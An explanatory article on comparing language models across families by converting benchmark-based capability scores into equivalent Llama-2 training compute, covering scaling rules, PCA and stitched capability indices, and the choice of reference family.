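# Comparing AI models from different families by their equivalent compute in a reference family

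## What it means to state a model's ability in another family's compute

Reference-equivalent compute expresses a language model's ability as the amount of training compute that a model from another family, the reference family, would need to match it. Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto (2024) use this measure in *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance*, with Llama-2, a set of openly released models from Meta, as the reference family. They therefore express a model's ability in units of Llama-2 training compute, regardless of who built the model or how it was trained.

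It makes sense to state a model's ability in another family's compute because developers get very different amounts of ability from the same compute. Ability tracks compute closely within one family but much more loosely across families.

### Families and the 6ND rule

A language model is a neural network that learns to predict text. Its parameters are its adjustable numbers, and its training tokens are the words and word fragments it learns from. A model family is a group of models of several sizes that one developer made with one training recipe. *Llama 2* (Touvron, Martin and colleagues, 2023) describes a typical family of four models with 7 to 70 billion parameters, each trained on 2 trillion tokens. The recipe is nearly the same for all four. The two larger models have a lower learning rate and a variant of the attention mechanism that makes them more efficient to run, but most of the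 difference in ability comes from scale.

Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations, or FLOP, that go into training. For a standard dense transformer, the usual design for language models, a simple rule gives it:

C ≈ 6ND

Here N is the number of parameters and D is the number of training tokens. The factor 6 comes from *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (Kaplan, McCandlish et al., 2020). When the network processes a token, each parameter takes part in one multiplication and one addition, which makes 2N operations. The backward pass, which computes how to adjust the parameters, takes about twice as many, another 4N. For Llama-2 7B, the training compute is 6 × 7 billion × 2 trillion = 8.4 × 10²² FLOP.

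The rule is approximate. *Reconciling Kaplan and Chinchilla Scaling Laws* (2024) points out that Kaplan and colleagues left out the embedding parameters (the tables that turn tokens into vectors), whereas the later Chinchilla study counted all parameters. *ScAn-Bench* (2026) keeps the factor of 6 but adds terms for sequence length and vocabulary size. These refinements matter little here because the method uses the logarithm of compute. A 10% error in C shifts log₁₀ C by about 0.04, while the Llama-2 family spans a full unit on that scale.

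| Model | Training compute (FLOP) | MMLU | Commonsense reasoning | Code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2 7B | 8.4 × 10²² | 45.3 | 63.9 | 16.8 |
| Llama-2 13B | 1.6 × 10²³ | 54.8 | 66.9 | 24.5 |
| Llama-2 34B | 4.1 × 10²³ | 62.6 | 69.9 | 27.8 |
| Llama-2 70B | 8.4 × 10²³ | 68.9 | 71.9 | 37.5 |

The values in the compute column come from the 6ND rule, and the scores come from Touvron and colleagues. Each score is an accuracy, the percentage of a benchmark's questions that the model answers correctly. MMLU is a large set of four-option exam questions on academic subjects.

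### How accuracy rises with compute

Compute goes on a logarithmic axis because Kaplan and colleagues found that a model's loss, its average error in predicting text, falls as a power of training compute when model size and data are well chosen. Each tenfold increase in compute cut the loss by the same proportion, about 11% at their fitted exponent.

Accuracy cannot follow a straight line on that axis for long, since it has to stay between 0 and 100%. The standard remedy is the logistic curve, an S-shape that is steep in the middle and flat at both ends. With accuracy A as a fraction, it says:

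log(A / (1 − A)) ≈ β log C + α

The left-hand side is the log-odds of a correct answer. It rises by β each time log C rises by one, but the effect on accuracy depends on the starting accuracy. One extra unit of log-odds (in natural logarithms) raises accuracy from 50% to 73%, but only from 95% to 98%. Ruan and colleagues, who write the equation for errors rather than correct answers, take the form from earlier work by Lukas Finnveden and David Owen. The values of α and β hold for one family on one benchmark, so a curve fitted to Llama-2 does not directly apply to other families. On multiple-choice tests, the lower end of the curve must also be set to the guessing rate instead of zero.

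### Why raw compute and raw accuracy fall short

Compute predicts ability this well only for a fixed training recipe, so models from different families can't be ranked reliably by their own compute. Falcon-180B, an open model from Abu Dhabi's Technology Innovation Institute, took 3.78 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train, 4.5 times as much as Llama-2 70B. Yet in the table of benchmark results that Ruan and colleagues compiled, Falcon-180B scored 69.6% on MMLU and Llama-2 70B scored 69.8%. In the same table, BLOOM, a large multilingual model, took 17 times the compute of Microsoft's small phi-2 but scored only 31% on MMLU, compared with 58% for phi-2.

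Model size is also an unreliable measure of ability. DeepMind's Chinchilla scored 67.6% on MMLU, 7.6 points above the lab's much larger Gopher, according to *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (2022).

The problem persists with newer models. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks trends in AI, judges that GPT-5's final training run used less compute than GPT-4.5's because OpenAI focused on post-training (the training that follows the main run on text). Yet *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) scores GPT-5 at 2.65 and GPT-4.5 at 2.09 on a common capability scale. The best models were gaining about 0.55 a year on that scale, so GPT-5 was ahead by about a year of progress despite using less compute.

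Many developers train small models on far more text than is compute-efficient, so that the models need less compute to run. This inflates their training compute relative to their ability. *Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities* (2025) therefore replaces each model's training compute with the lowest amount that would have produced the same loss under a published scaling law. This corrects for the split between parameters and tokens, but not for better data or a better architecture.

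Raw accuracy does measure the outcome, but it separates models poorly near the bottom and top of a benchmark's range. The Pythia models, a research series of eight sizes, span a 170-fold range of compute, yet the smallest and largest both score about 25% on MMLU, the score expected from random guessing. On HellaSwag, a test of commonsense sentence completion, the same two models score 27% and 70%. HellaSwag is less useful for comparing stronger models. Llama-3 70B took 7.5 times the compute of Llama-2 70B and gained 9 points on MMLU, but less than one point on HellaSwag (87.3% to 88.0%). Ho and colleagues add that errors in a benchmark's questions can keep the highest achievable score below 100%.

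Between a test's floor and ceiling, a percentage point does not correspond to a fixed multiple of compute. Going from Llama-2 7B to 70B multiplies compute by ten and adds 24 points on MMLU, 21 on code and 8 on commonsense reasoning. The compute multiple per point also varies within a single test. On MMLU, going from 7B to 13B slightly less than doubles compute and adds 9.5 points, while going from 34B to 70B slightly more than doubles it and adds 6.3.

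Combining many benchmarks into one score makes it possible to compare both weaker and stronger models than a single benchmark can, but the score's units are still hard to interpret. Ho and colleagues concede that it is unclear what a capability of around 2.6 means. They offer two translations, into multiples of the jump from GPT-4 to GPT-5 and into the length of task that a model can complete, measured in human working time. Training compute is a third option. It is useful because "twice as much" compute has a definite meaning, and researchers have already measured the effect of doubling it within a family.

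### Reading across to the reference family

The method has three operations.

1. Score all the models on the same tests and reduce the results to one capability score per model.
2. Take the reference family, whose training compute is on record, plot its scores against the logarithm of compute, and draw a straight line through the points. This line is the reference curve.
3. For any other model, start at its capability score, go across to the reference curve, and read the compute underneath. That figure is the model's reference-equivalent compute.

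If MMLU alone is the capability score, Falcon-180B matches Llama-2 70B, so its equivalent compute is Llama-2 70B's training compute, about 8.4 × 10²³ FLOP. This example needs no fitting because a model in the reference family has the same score. In general, a line fitted to the reference family is used to interpolate between its members.

The method assumes that a single number can stand for a model's ability, and that this number rises linearly with log compute in the reference family. The evidence for the second assumption is decent. Ruan and colleagues found that their main capability measure rose linearly with log compute in each family they plotted, with R² above 0.9, though most families contain only a handful of models. The method does not assume that model m lies on such a line, or that there are other models in its family. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*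 (2026) explains that the coefficients that convert scale into capability are specific to the family, while the capabilities themselves come from observed benchmark results, so a model with no published training details can still be placed on the scale.

### Where the idea came from

Hernandez, Kaplan and colleagues had already expressed one training setup in the units of another in *Scaling Laws for Transfer* (2021), using data instead of compute. To measure what a model gains from training on ordinary text before training on code in the programming language Python, they trained some models on Python from scratch and others on text first and then on Python. They then compared the models' losses on held-out Python code. Their unit, "effective data transferred", is the additional Python data that a from-scratch model of the same size would have needed to reach the loss of the model trained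 on text first.

In their worked example, a 40-million-parameter model learned from text and then from 300,000 characters of Python. To match it, a model without the text would have needed about 1,000 times as much extra Python, some 300 million characters. For small Python datasets the quantity followed a simple law:

D_T = k · D_F^α · N^β

D_T is the effective data transferred, D_F the amount of Python in the fine-tuning set and N the number of parameters. For text to Python, the exponents were α = 0.18 and β = 0.38. Since α is well below 1, the benefit grows much more slowly than the Python dataset, so each real character of Python corresponds to fewer effective ones as the dataset grows. When Python was plentiful, pre-training on text could even make small models worse. The exchange rate between the two training setups therefore depended on the model size and the amount of Python.

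Davidson, Denain and colleagues (2023) used compute instead of data as the measure in *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*. They took improvements made after the main training, such as better prompting or access to tools, and estimated how much extra training compute would have raised performance equally. Most of the techniques they surveyed were worth more than a fivefold increase in training compute, and some were worth more than a twentyfold increase. They based these figures on published results and ran no new experiments.

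In both cases, a model is compared with a modified version of itself. Ruan and colleagues instead use a whole family as the reference, and model m can come from any developer, with a different architecture and different data. They call the result "f-equivalent FLOPs", which is the same as reference-equivalent compute.

### The equivalent and the multiplier

Readers often confuse two numbers that the method can produce. Reference-equivalent compute is the amount of compute read from the reference curve. The compute multiplier is that amount divided by the compute actually used to train model m. For Falcon-180B, again on MMLU alone, the equivalent is 8.4 × 10²³ FLOP and the actual compute is 3.78 × 10²⁴ FLOP, so the multiplier is about 0.22. Judging by that test, Falcon's developers got roughly a fifth as much out of each operation as Meta did with Llama-2. A Llama-2 model that sits on the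 reference curve has a multiplier of 1 by construction.

To calculate the equivalent, we need only test scores for model m. Mistral-7B scores 64.2% on MMLU, between Llama-2 7B (43.8% in the same table, a little below Meta's own figure) and Llama-2 70B, so its equivalent lies between 8.4 × 10²² and 8.4 × 10²³ FLOP. But Ruan and colleagues found no public figure for its training tokens, so we can't calculate its actual compute or divide the equivalent by it. They found no figure for GPT-4 either. An equivalent for GPT-4 would describe how much Llama-2 training compute its scores correspond to, not how much compute OpenAI used.

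The denominator can be misleading even when the token count is published. Phi-2, trained with 2.3 × 10²² FLOP, beats Llama-2 7B on MMLU, which puts its multiplier above 3.7. But Ruan and colleagues warn that other models generated part of phi-2's training text, and that the FLOP count leaves out the compute used to generate it. Including that compute would lower the multiplier but leave the equivalent compute unchanged.

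Researchers who compare training methods inside one laboratory compute both numbers, usually using loss instead of a capability score. *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control* (2026) first fits a curve to a baseline model's loss over the course of training, then inverts the curve to find how many baseline steps correspond to a variant's loss. It then divides that number by the baseline's own step-equivalent to get a "compute ratio".

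A multiplier should also be stated with the scale it applies to. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) defines it as a function of compute, so a single number gives its value at only one compute level. *Latent Feedback Is a Compute and Data Amplifier* (2026) measures the multiplier of a modified transformer that uses about 1.2 times as much compute per token as the standard one. A 60-million-parameter version had a multiplier of 1.91 when trained with 400 distinct tokens per parameter and enough compute for the standard model to make two passes over them. It therefore needed little more than half the compute the standard model would need for the same performance. With a one-pass budget and fewer than about 75 distinct tokens per parameter, the multiplier fell below 1, meaning the modification used more compute than it saved.

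## Putting models from all families on one capability score

The method starts from a capability score, which can come from a single benchmark, the loss on a fixed text, or a combination of many benchmarks.

### One benchmark, one text or many tests

Using a single benchmark takes the least work, and it is clear what the score measures. This is adequate when all the models score in the middle of the benchmark's range, as Falcon-180B and Llama-2 70B do on MMLU. But the benchmark's quirks directly affect the equivalent compute, and most benchmarks become too easy within a few years or even months.

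A single benchmark also tends to predict other abilities less well than a combined score. Ho and colleagues compared several scores with the length of software tasks that a model can complete, measured by how long the tasks take humans. Their combined score explained 85% of the variation in the logarithm of task length. GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, explained 75%, and the median for the 18 benchmarks with enough data was 62%. FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, explained 97%, but with data on only about ten models.

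Loss on a fixed text works well for comparing models within one laboratory because it falls smoothly as models improve and has no guessing floor. It is harder to compare across developers. Models split text into tokens differently, and a model with longer tokens has more to predict at each step, so its loss per token is higher even if it predicts the whole text equally well. Dividing the total loss by the number of characters corrects for this, but developers of closed models rarely release the probabilities needed to calculate the loss. A model trained on text similar to the test passage also has an advantage that may not carry over to other tasks. *Sloth* (Polo, Somerstep and colleagues, 2024) notes that loss figures on the right datasets may not be available at all. A scale that includes models like GPT-4 therefore has to use benchmark results.

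Combining benchmarks makes sense only if they rank models in largely the same order, which they do. Epoch AI found a median rank correlation of 0.73 across 17 benchmarks, where 1 would mean that two benchmarks put the models in the same order. The median was 0.79 for benchmarks in the same category and still 0.68 for benchmarks in different ones. These figures probably overstate the agreement somewhat. Epoch AI's *Benchmark scores are well correlated* notes that sparse scores spread over many years raise correlations, because models built years apart differ on almost any task.

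### Principal components

Ruan and colleagues use principal component analysis (PCA), a standard technique for replacing many correlated measurements with a few summary scores, to combine benchmark results. They do this in four steps.

1. They take 77 base models from 21 families. The set includes general models such as Llama and Qwen, the Phi models trained on synthetic text, and code models such as StarCoder. They leave out instruction-tuned models at this stage to keep the effects of post-training out of the analysis.
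2. They collect each model's results on eight benchmarks: MMLU for general knowledge; ARC-Challenge, HellaSwag and WinoGrande for commonsense reasoning; GSM8K for school mathematics; HumanEval for programming; TruthfulQA for truthfulness; and XWinograd for languages other than English. The results come from public leaderboards that test all models the same way, or from a standard evaluation program.
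3. They arrange the results in a table with one row per model and one column per benchmark. Less than 1% of the entries are missing, and they fill these with estimates based on the pattern in the rest of the table.
4. They calculate the weights that turn a row of benchmark results into summary scores.

In the last step, a model's score on the first component is a weighted sum of its benchmark results:

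S₁ = γ₁B₁ + γ₂B₂ + … + γ₈B₈

B₁ to B₈ are the model's results and γ₁ to γ₈ are the weights, whose squares add up to 1. PCA picks the weights that spread the models out as much as possible along S₁. Each later component captures as much as possible of the remaining variation, using weights at right angles to all the earlier sets.

If two benchmarks have equal spread and correlation r, the first principal component is the sum of the two results (up to a constant factor) and the second is their difference. The sum accounts for (1 + r)/2 of the variation. At r = 0.73, that is about 87%, so one number can replace two strongly correlated results with little loss.

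For the eight real benchmarks, the first component explained nearly 80% of the variation and the first three about 97%. If all eight had equal spread and every pair were equally correlated, an 80% share would correspond to a pairwise correlation of about 0.77. The first component is a weighted average of all the benchmarks, so Ruan and colleagues call it general capability. The second emphasises mathematics and coding, and they interpret it as reasoning. The third mainly reflects programming. A separate analysis of instruction-tuned models, including GPT-4 and Claude 2, gave similar components.

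The reference curve needs one number, and the simplest choice is the first component. When Ruan and colleagues want to predict a particular task, they instead fit the weighted sum of all three components that best predicts it:

P = β₁S₁ + β₂S₂ + β₃S₃ + α

The capability score P then depends on the task. For agent tasks, in which a model must take many actions in a row, the fitted weight on HumanEval is large, so programming skill counts for more than it does in the general score. One model can therefore have a different Llama-2 compute equivalent for each target task.

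Adding a model to a PCA scale is easy because it only requires multiplying the model's results by fixed weights, but the model must have a result on nearly every benchmark. PCA also works directly on accuracy, without correcting for the flat ends of the logistic curve.

### Stitching benchmarks together

Ho and colleagues, who work at Epoch AI and Google DeepMind, deal with a table that is mostly empty. Their 179 models and 38 benchmarks would make 6,802 entries, but only 1,324 scores exist, fewer than a fifth. New models rarely take old tests, and nobody goes back to run old models on every new one. Ho and colleagues therefore estimate the difficulty of the benchmarks together with the capability of the models:

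score(m, b) = σ(α_b(C_m − D_b))

Here σ is the logistic curve, σ(x) = 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ). C_m is the capability of model m, D_b is the difficulty of benchmark b, and α_b is the benchmark's slope. A model whose capability equals a benchmark's difficulty should score 50% on it. A large α_b means scores rise from near 0 to near 100% over a narrow range of capability.

On a hypothetical benchmark with difficulty 2 and slope 3, GPT-4, at 1.60 on this scale, should score about 23%, and GPT-5, at 2.65, about 88%. On an easier benchmark with difficulty 0 and slope 1, they should score 83% and 93%. Two models that share no benchmark can be compared if a chain of other models and tests connects them. For this reason, Ho and colleagues drop any model with results on three or fewer benchmarks.

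The fit adjusts 255 numbers (179 capabilities, 38 difficulties and 38 slopes) to bring the predicted scores as close as possible to the real ones, with a mild penalty on extreme values. Neither the fit nor PCA uses training compute or release dates, so if the next step of the method shows that capability scores within a family rise in a straight line with log compute, that is a finding about the models.

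The equation doesn't determine the scale's origin or unit. Adding 5 to every capability and difficulty doesn't change any difference C_m − D_b. Halving all capabilities and difficulties while doubling all slopes also leaves every predicted score unchanged, so the data can't be used to choose between these versions. Ho and colleagues fix the scale by setting one benchmark, WinoGrande, to difficulty 0 and slope 1. A model with capability 0 then has an expected score of 50% on WinoGrande, the same as guessing, because each question has two options. A capability of 0 doesn't mean zero ability, and a model at 2.6 is not twice as capable as one at 1.3.

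Shifting or rescaling the capability score does not change a model's reference-equivalent compute. Both the model's score and the reference curve change in the same way, so the curve still reaches the model's score at the same compute.

The fit is decent. Predicted scores explained on average 71% of the variation in real scores for benchmarks with more than 25 scores, and 81% for those with more than 40. The fit is weaker for the newest and hardest tests. Few models do well on them, so most results lie on the flat lower part of the curve, and Ho and colleagues suspect that their estimates of these tests' difficulty are too high. The results also depend on how people group questions into benchmarks. Splitting a benchmark into two halves of similar difficulty would make its questions count double, because the fit uses average scores and not answers to individual questions.

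### The Epoch Capabilities Index

Epoch AI still uses the method in its Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which it updates as new results come in, and it publishes the code. It fixes the scale with two models instead of one benchmark, setting Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. In theory, ten points represent the same gain in capability anywhere on the scale, though this assumes that scores on every benchmark follow the same S-shaped curve.

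Epoch AI scores a model on the index only if it has results on at least four benchmarks. It refits all models and benchmarks together, so a model's score can shift even when nobody has tested it again. The two anchor values may also change in future. Anyone reading equivalents from the index should therefore take the reference family's scores and the other models' scores from the same edition.

Some benchmark results come from the developers, who may publish only the flattering ones. Epoch AI tries to offset this by running its own evaluations and collecting results from independent leaderboards, which report both good and bad scores. Epoch AI also warns that a highly specialised model can receive a low ECI despite being very capable in its own field.

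### Shared skills with family-specific efficiency

In both PCA and the stitching model, benchmark results alone determine a model's score. Polo and colleagues also use the model's size and training tokens. Their scaling law, called Sloth (short for Skills Scaling Laws), assumes that a few hidden skills, such as reasoning and instruction following, produce the results on all benchmarks. For skill k in family i, they write:

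θ_ik = α_ik + β_k1 log s + β_k2 log t + β_k3 (log s)(log t)

The model has s parameters and t training tokens. The three β values are the same for all families, so every family's skills respond to size and data in the same way. Only α_ik differs between families. It represents how efficiently a family turns its resources into that skill, and it includes the effects of everything particular to the family, such as data quality or post-training. Each benchmark's expected score is an S-shaped function of a weighted sum of the skills, with a lower limit to account for guessing.

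Since only α_ik is specific to a family, one model is enough to place a new family on the scale. Ruan and colleagues also let the slope vary by family, so they need several models of different sizes from each one. Polo and colleagues extended Ruan and colleagues' data to 30 families and tested their own law on 12 benchmarks by leaving out one family at a time. Its average prediction errors were competitive with those of the other laws they tried. Different sets of skills give exactly the same predictions, as different origins and units do in the stitching model, so Polo and colleagues choose the set that is easiest to interpret.

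Sloth is mainly meant to predict how well a larger model in a family will perform before anyone trains it. It is less suited to scoring finished models whose training details are unknown, because it needs parameter and token counts, which developers of closed models keep private. Because its slopes are shared across families, it also makes the strong assumption that the skill gap between two families is the same at every combination of model size and training tokens. However, it can estimate different skills for two models with the same training compute if one is larger and the other was trained on more text, whereas a reference curve based on compute alone treats them as identical.

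### Is the general score only model size?

One objection is that the general score may measure little more than parameter count. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, a master's thesis from the University of Oxford, raises it against two kinds of statistical model. Factor models, borrowed from psychology, explain test results by hidden abilities plus an error term for each test. They leave out model size, and the thesis argues that their largest factor becomes a proxy for it. The observational scaling laws of Ruan and colleagues extract abilities with PCA, which has no error term, so quirks of a test's wording or answer format count as ability. The thesis argues that the first principal component is also a proxy for size.

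The thesis proposes an alternative, the "structured capabilities" model, in which size influences abilities and abilities produce the test results, with some error. To test it, the thesis uses 4,395 openly released models and 19 subtasks of BIG-Bench Hard, a collection of difficult reasoning and language problems. The average correlation between subtasks is 0.64, and still 0.48 after removing the effect of parameter count. The table below shows how much of the subtasks' shared variation the two largest factors explain under three versions of the factor model.

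| Results converted to log-odds? | Model size included? | Largest factor | Second largest |
|---|---|---|---|
| No | No | 72% | 16% |
| Yes | No | 41% | 37% |
| Yes | Yes (structured capabilities) | 41% | 36% |

In the plain version, the factor with the 72% share has the highest weight on 15 of the 19 subtasks, and parameter count explains 47% of its variation. The thesis concludes that the general factor is an illusion caused by size, but its results suggest that the single dominant factor comes more from treating accuracy as linear than from ignoring size. The factor breaks up once the accuracies are converted to log-odds, before size is added to the model, and adding size then barely changes the shares. Including size improved the fit on measures that penalise complexity but slightly worsened it on measures that don't.

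The thesis also compares how well the methods predict a subtask's highest scores. It removes one subtask at a time, estimates abilities from the other 18, fits the relationship between those abilities and the removed subtask on the lowest 80% of its scores, and predicts the top 20%. The average squared error, in log-odds, was 1.16 for structured capabilities, 1.47 for PCA, and 3.56 for parameter count alone. The difference between structured capabilities and PCA is not statistically significant (p = 0.64), and a single subtask, on the order of events in time, accounts for about 70% of it.

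Those figures are mildly reassuring for a reference-family scale. The method needs a score that rises with model scale, so some overlap with size is welcome. The score would be useless only if it reflected nothing but size, and both kinds of ability estimate predicted the missing subtasks much better than size did. The log-odds result gives some reason to prefer the stitching model's S-shaped curve to PCA on raw accuracy. However, all of this evidence comes from one collection of multiple-choice problems, and the 4,395 models share just 64 architectures, so they are far from independent.

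### How well one number fits

The thesis settled on five factors for BIG-Bench Hard, but the *ADELE technical blog* notes that Burnell and colleagues found three in language models' test results, which they labelled reasoning, comprehension and language modelling, and that Ilić found a single general factor. The number evidently depends on which models and tests go into the analysis. For comparing models across families, the number of factors matters less than how large the errors become when using a single score.

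Ho and colleagues check this with residuals, the differences between a model's real scores and the scores predicted from its capability. On most benchmarks the residuals are modest. On SWE-bench Verified, where models fix real bugs in software projects, Claude Sonnet 4.5 did better than predicted and Gemini 2.0 Flash did worse. On GeoBench, which tests models on images as well as text, Gemini models did better than predicted and several Claude models did worse. Random errors would be unlikely to group by developer. Ho and colleagues treat this pattern as weak evidence that Anthropic had concentrated more on code and Google DeepMind more on tasks with images.

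Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* uses PCA to look for the same pattern. The analysis covers benchmarks created since 2023 and models with at least eight scores. It fills in each missing score with a distance-weighted average of the five nearest neighbours' scores. The first component explains about half of the variation, and all its weights are positive, so it again looks like general capability. The second is only borderline significant because it is barely larger than the components that appear in random data of the same shape.

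The second component still has a recognisable meaning. It gives positive weight to tests in which a model works as an agent, such as operating a computer or doing office tasks, and negative weight to tests of video understanding, visual physics and very hard mathematics. The five highest-scoring models are all Claude models, and the five lowest are all from OpenAI, with GPT-5 at the bottom. The "Claudiness" in the title therefore means strong agent skills combined with weaker vision and mathematics. Because the component is orthogonal to general capability, GPT-5's low score reflects its profile of strengths, not its overall level.

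The first component's share is much smaller here than the nearly 80% that Ruan and colleagues found. Part of the difference probably comes from the choice of models. Their 77 base models range from very small ones that barely beat guessing to Falcon-180B, and across such a range almost every test ranks the models the same way. Epoch AI's models are closer in capability, so their particular strengths account for more of the differences between them. The gaps in the data and the method used to fill them will also have had an effect. A single score is therefore most reliable for comparing models that are far apart in capability. For two models of similar general capability, the difference in equivalent compute may depend mainly on which benchmarks went into the score.

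It is also unclear why one component dominates. Epoch AI describes two possibilities. In a "deep" world, one ability underlies performance on seemingly unrelated tasks, so a developer who improves it improves performance on all of them. In a "contingent" world, the abilities are separate and rise together only because customers want all of them and developers pay for the work. Benchmark scores would look nearly the same in both worlds. Epoch AI takes the Claude component as slight evidence for the contingent world, because Anthropic's focus on agentic coding did not make its models exceptional at advanced mathematics.

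In a deep world, a model that matches a certain amount of Llama-2 compute on the benchmarks should roughly match it on other tasks too, but in a contingent world that holds only for tasks that both developers have worked on to a similar degree.

### When to score each domain separately

A separate score for each domain is better when the question concerns one kind of work, when some of the models are specialists, or when models from the same developer have similar residuals. For example, an average that includes geography and school mathematics is of little use for judging how dangerous a model could be in cyberattacks. It could even mislead, since weak results in other fields can offset a strong result in the relevant one.

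Epoch AI publishes versions of its index for mathematics, software engineering and cybersecurity. It scales each domain's scores to the level of the general index, which makes them comparable with general scores. *Domain-specific ECI* gives the example of a model with a Math ECI of 160 and a general ECI of 155. This model does as well in mathematics as one would expect from a model with a general ECI of 160, but less well on other benchmarks. Because of the scaling, the domain scores cannot show whether models are improving faster in mathematics than in programming.

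Domain scores are also noisier than general ones, because Epoch AI requires only two benchmarks within a domain, so one odd result can move the score a long way. The mathematics and software scores use subsets of the general index's benchmarks, whereas the cybersecurity score adds many tests of its own, and a model can have a cybersecurity score without qualifying for a general one.

A domain score also needs its own reference curve, fitted to the reference family's results in that domain. For code, the Llama-2 models' results are far enough apart to fit a line. If a domain's benchmarks were all so hard that every Llama-2 model scored close to zero, the curve would have no usable slope, and the domain score could not be converted into Llama-2 compute.

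## Choosing the reference family, fitting its curve and reading off the equivalent

The reference family supplies the unit, so the choice of family affects every equivalent. A badly trained family needs more compute to reach any given score, so every other model's equivalent comes out larger than it would with a well-trained family.

### What a reference family needs

A good reference family has five properties.

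- Its developer used one recipe for all sizes. If the larger models also had better data, the reference curve would credit the whole improvement to compute.
- It has several sizes. Any two points lie on a straight line, so it takes at least three models to see whether the relation is straight at all.
- Its training compute is public. In practice this means that the developer has published the parameter and token counts.
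- It covers a wide range of compute, and its models score above guessing and below the ceiling across that range.
- Its results come from the same tests as everyone else's, under the same protocol: the same question format, the same number of solved examples in the prompt and the same way of extracting an answer.

The test protocol affects the equivalent. Meta reports an MMLU score of 45.3% for Llama-2 7B, while the public leaderboard that Ruan and colleagues used has 43.8%. The Llama-2 family gains 26 points on MMLU for a tenfold increase in compute, so the 1.5-point difference corresponds to about 14% more compute. Protocols are harder to match for closed models. Ruan and colleagues could not run the GPT and Claude models under the protocol they used for open ones, partly because the developers do not release the probabilities that some tests require. They took most of those scores from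 the developers' reports, so an equivalent for GPT-4 compares results from different protocols.

### Families that developers have already released

Ruan and colleagues chose Llama-2 because in 2024 it was the most representative and widely used open family. The choice was sensible, since readers knew roughly what a Llama-2 model could do and most benchmarks already had Llama-2 results. But Llama-2 does well on only some of the criteria above. The table compares it with three other families from the data Ruan and colleagues compiled: Alibaba's Qwen1.5, the Pythia research models, and OPT, an earlier family from Meta.

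| Family | Sizes | Training compute (FLOP) | Largest ÷ smallest | Training tokens | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2 | 3 | 8.4 × 10²² to 8.4 × 10²³ | 10 | 2 trillion | 44–70% |
| Qwen1.5 | 7 | 7.2 × 10²¹ to 1.3 × 10²⁴ | 180 | 2.4 to 4 trillion | 39–77% |
| Pythia | 8 | 1.3 × 10²⁰ to 2.2 × 10²² | 170 | 0.3 trillion | 24–27% |
| OPT | 8 | 1.4 × 10²⁰ to 7.1 × 10²² | 510 | 0.18 trillion | 25–27% |

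Llama-2 has a uniform recipe and useful scores, but few sizes and a narrow range. The data omit the 34B model, and the remaining three are unevenly spaced in compute. The 13B model took 1.9 times the compute of the 7B, and the 70B took 5.4 times the compute of the 13B. The 70B model therefore determines the upper end of a least-squares line almost alone. If its score were 0.1 higher, the line at that point would rise by about 0.095.

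Qwen1.5 has more than twice as many sizes and a much wider range, but its training recipe is less uniform. The three smallest models were trained on 2.4 trillion tokens, the next three on 4 trillion and the largest on 3 trillion. In Pythia and OPT, the number of tokens is constant within each family over a wide range of compute, but their MMLU scores are close to guessing, so they could serve as a reference only for easier tests such as HellaSwag.

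Even when a family uses a uniform training recipe, the equivalent compute depends on how that recipe scales. Meta trained every Llama-2 model on 2 trillion tokens, so compute rises along the curve because the models get larger, not because they train on more text. The 7B model was trained on about 286 tokens per parameter and the 70B model on about 29. A Llama-2 equivalent is therefore the compute needed to reach a score by scaling as Meta did, which may not be the least compute that could reach it.

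### A suite trained to serve as a reference

The alternative is to train a family for the purpose, as Nezhurina, Raj and colleagues did on public European supercomputers in *open-sci-ref-0.02*. Their suite, open-sci-ref, has models with 0.13, 0.4, 1.3 and 1.7 billion parameters. They trained all four sizes on each of nine text datasets for 300 billion tokens, and a further set of 1.7B models for 1 trillion tokens. The models share an architecture, a tokenizer (the program that splits text into tokens) and a training procedure. The team evaluated them on 11 tests, with a fixed number of solved examples for each. They released the final models, the intermediate checkpoints (copies of a model saved during training), the logs and the code.

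A family's recipe includes its training data, so open-sci-ref amounts to nine small families that differ only in their data, and anyone who wants a reference curve must pick one of them.

Nezhurina and colleagues tuned the procedure on 1.3B models trained for 50 billion tokens, using C4, an older collection of web text, and FineWeb-Edu, a set of web pages filtered for educational value. They then compared the result with 1.7B models from Hugging Face. Their own models averaged 0.548 against Hugging Face's 0.506 on C4, and 0.567 against 0.541 on FineWeb-Edu, despite training on 300 billion tokens to Hugging Face's 350 billion. This check matters because a badly tuned reference would inflate every equivalent read from it.

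The datasets ranked in roughly the same order at every size. NVIDIA's Nemotron-CC-HQ and DCLM, both filtered web datasets, ranked highest, followed by FineWeb-Edu and HPLT-2.0, then the Pile and SlimPajama. Three of the nine datasets were built mainly from permissively licensed text. One of these, the English part of Common Corpus, was the weakest of all nine at the largest size, and another, Comma-0.1, did somewhat better.

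The third permissive dataset, MixtureVitae, did not fit the pattern. It contains much more mathematics, code and instruction-like text than the others. Models trained on it ranked near the bottom at 0.13B parameters but had caught up with those trained on FineWeb-Edu and HPLT-2.0 at 1.7B. At that size MixtureVitae averaged 0.56 against FineWeb-Edu's 0.57, but nearly all the catching up came from two of the 11 tests, MMLU and CommonsenseQA. On the other nine, FineWeb-Edu led by 0.64 to 0.59. Testing only the smallest models would have ranked MixtureVitae far too low, which is a good reason to include several sizes in a reference family.

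A model's equivalent compute depends on which of the nine is the reference. EuroLLM-1.7B, an outside model trained on many European languages, averages 0.52 on the 11 tests. The 1.7B open-sci-ref models trained on 300 billion tokens each took 3.1 × 10²¹ FLOP. The FineWeb-Edu model averages 0.57 and the Comma-0.1 model 0.50, so EuroLLM's equivalent is below 3.1 × 10²¹ FLOP with FineWeb-Edu as the reference and above it with Comma-0.1.

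Open-sci-ref is better documented than Llama-2 and its recipe is more tightly controlled, but its models are far too small to serve as a reference for most current models. The four sizes at 300 billion tokens cover a 13-fold range of compute, slightly wider than Llama-2's. The longest run used 1.0 × 10²² FLOP, an eighth of Llama-2 7B's compute. MMLU is also of little use for most of the suite. The 1.7B FineWeb-Edu model trained on 300 billion tokens scores 26%, barely above guessing.

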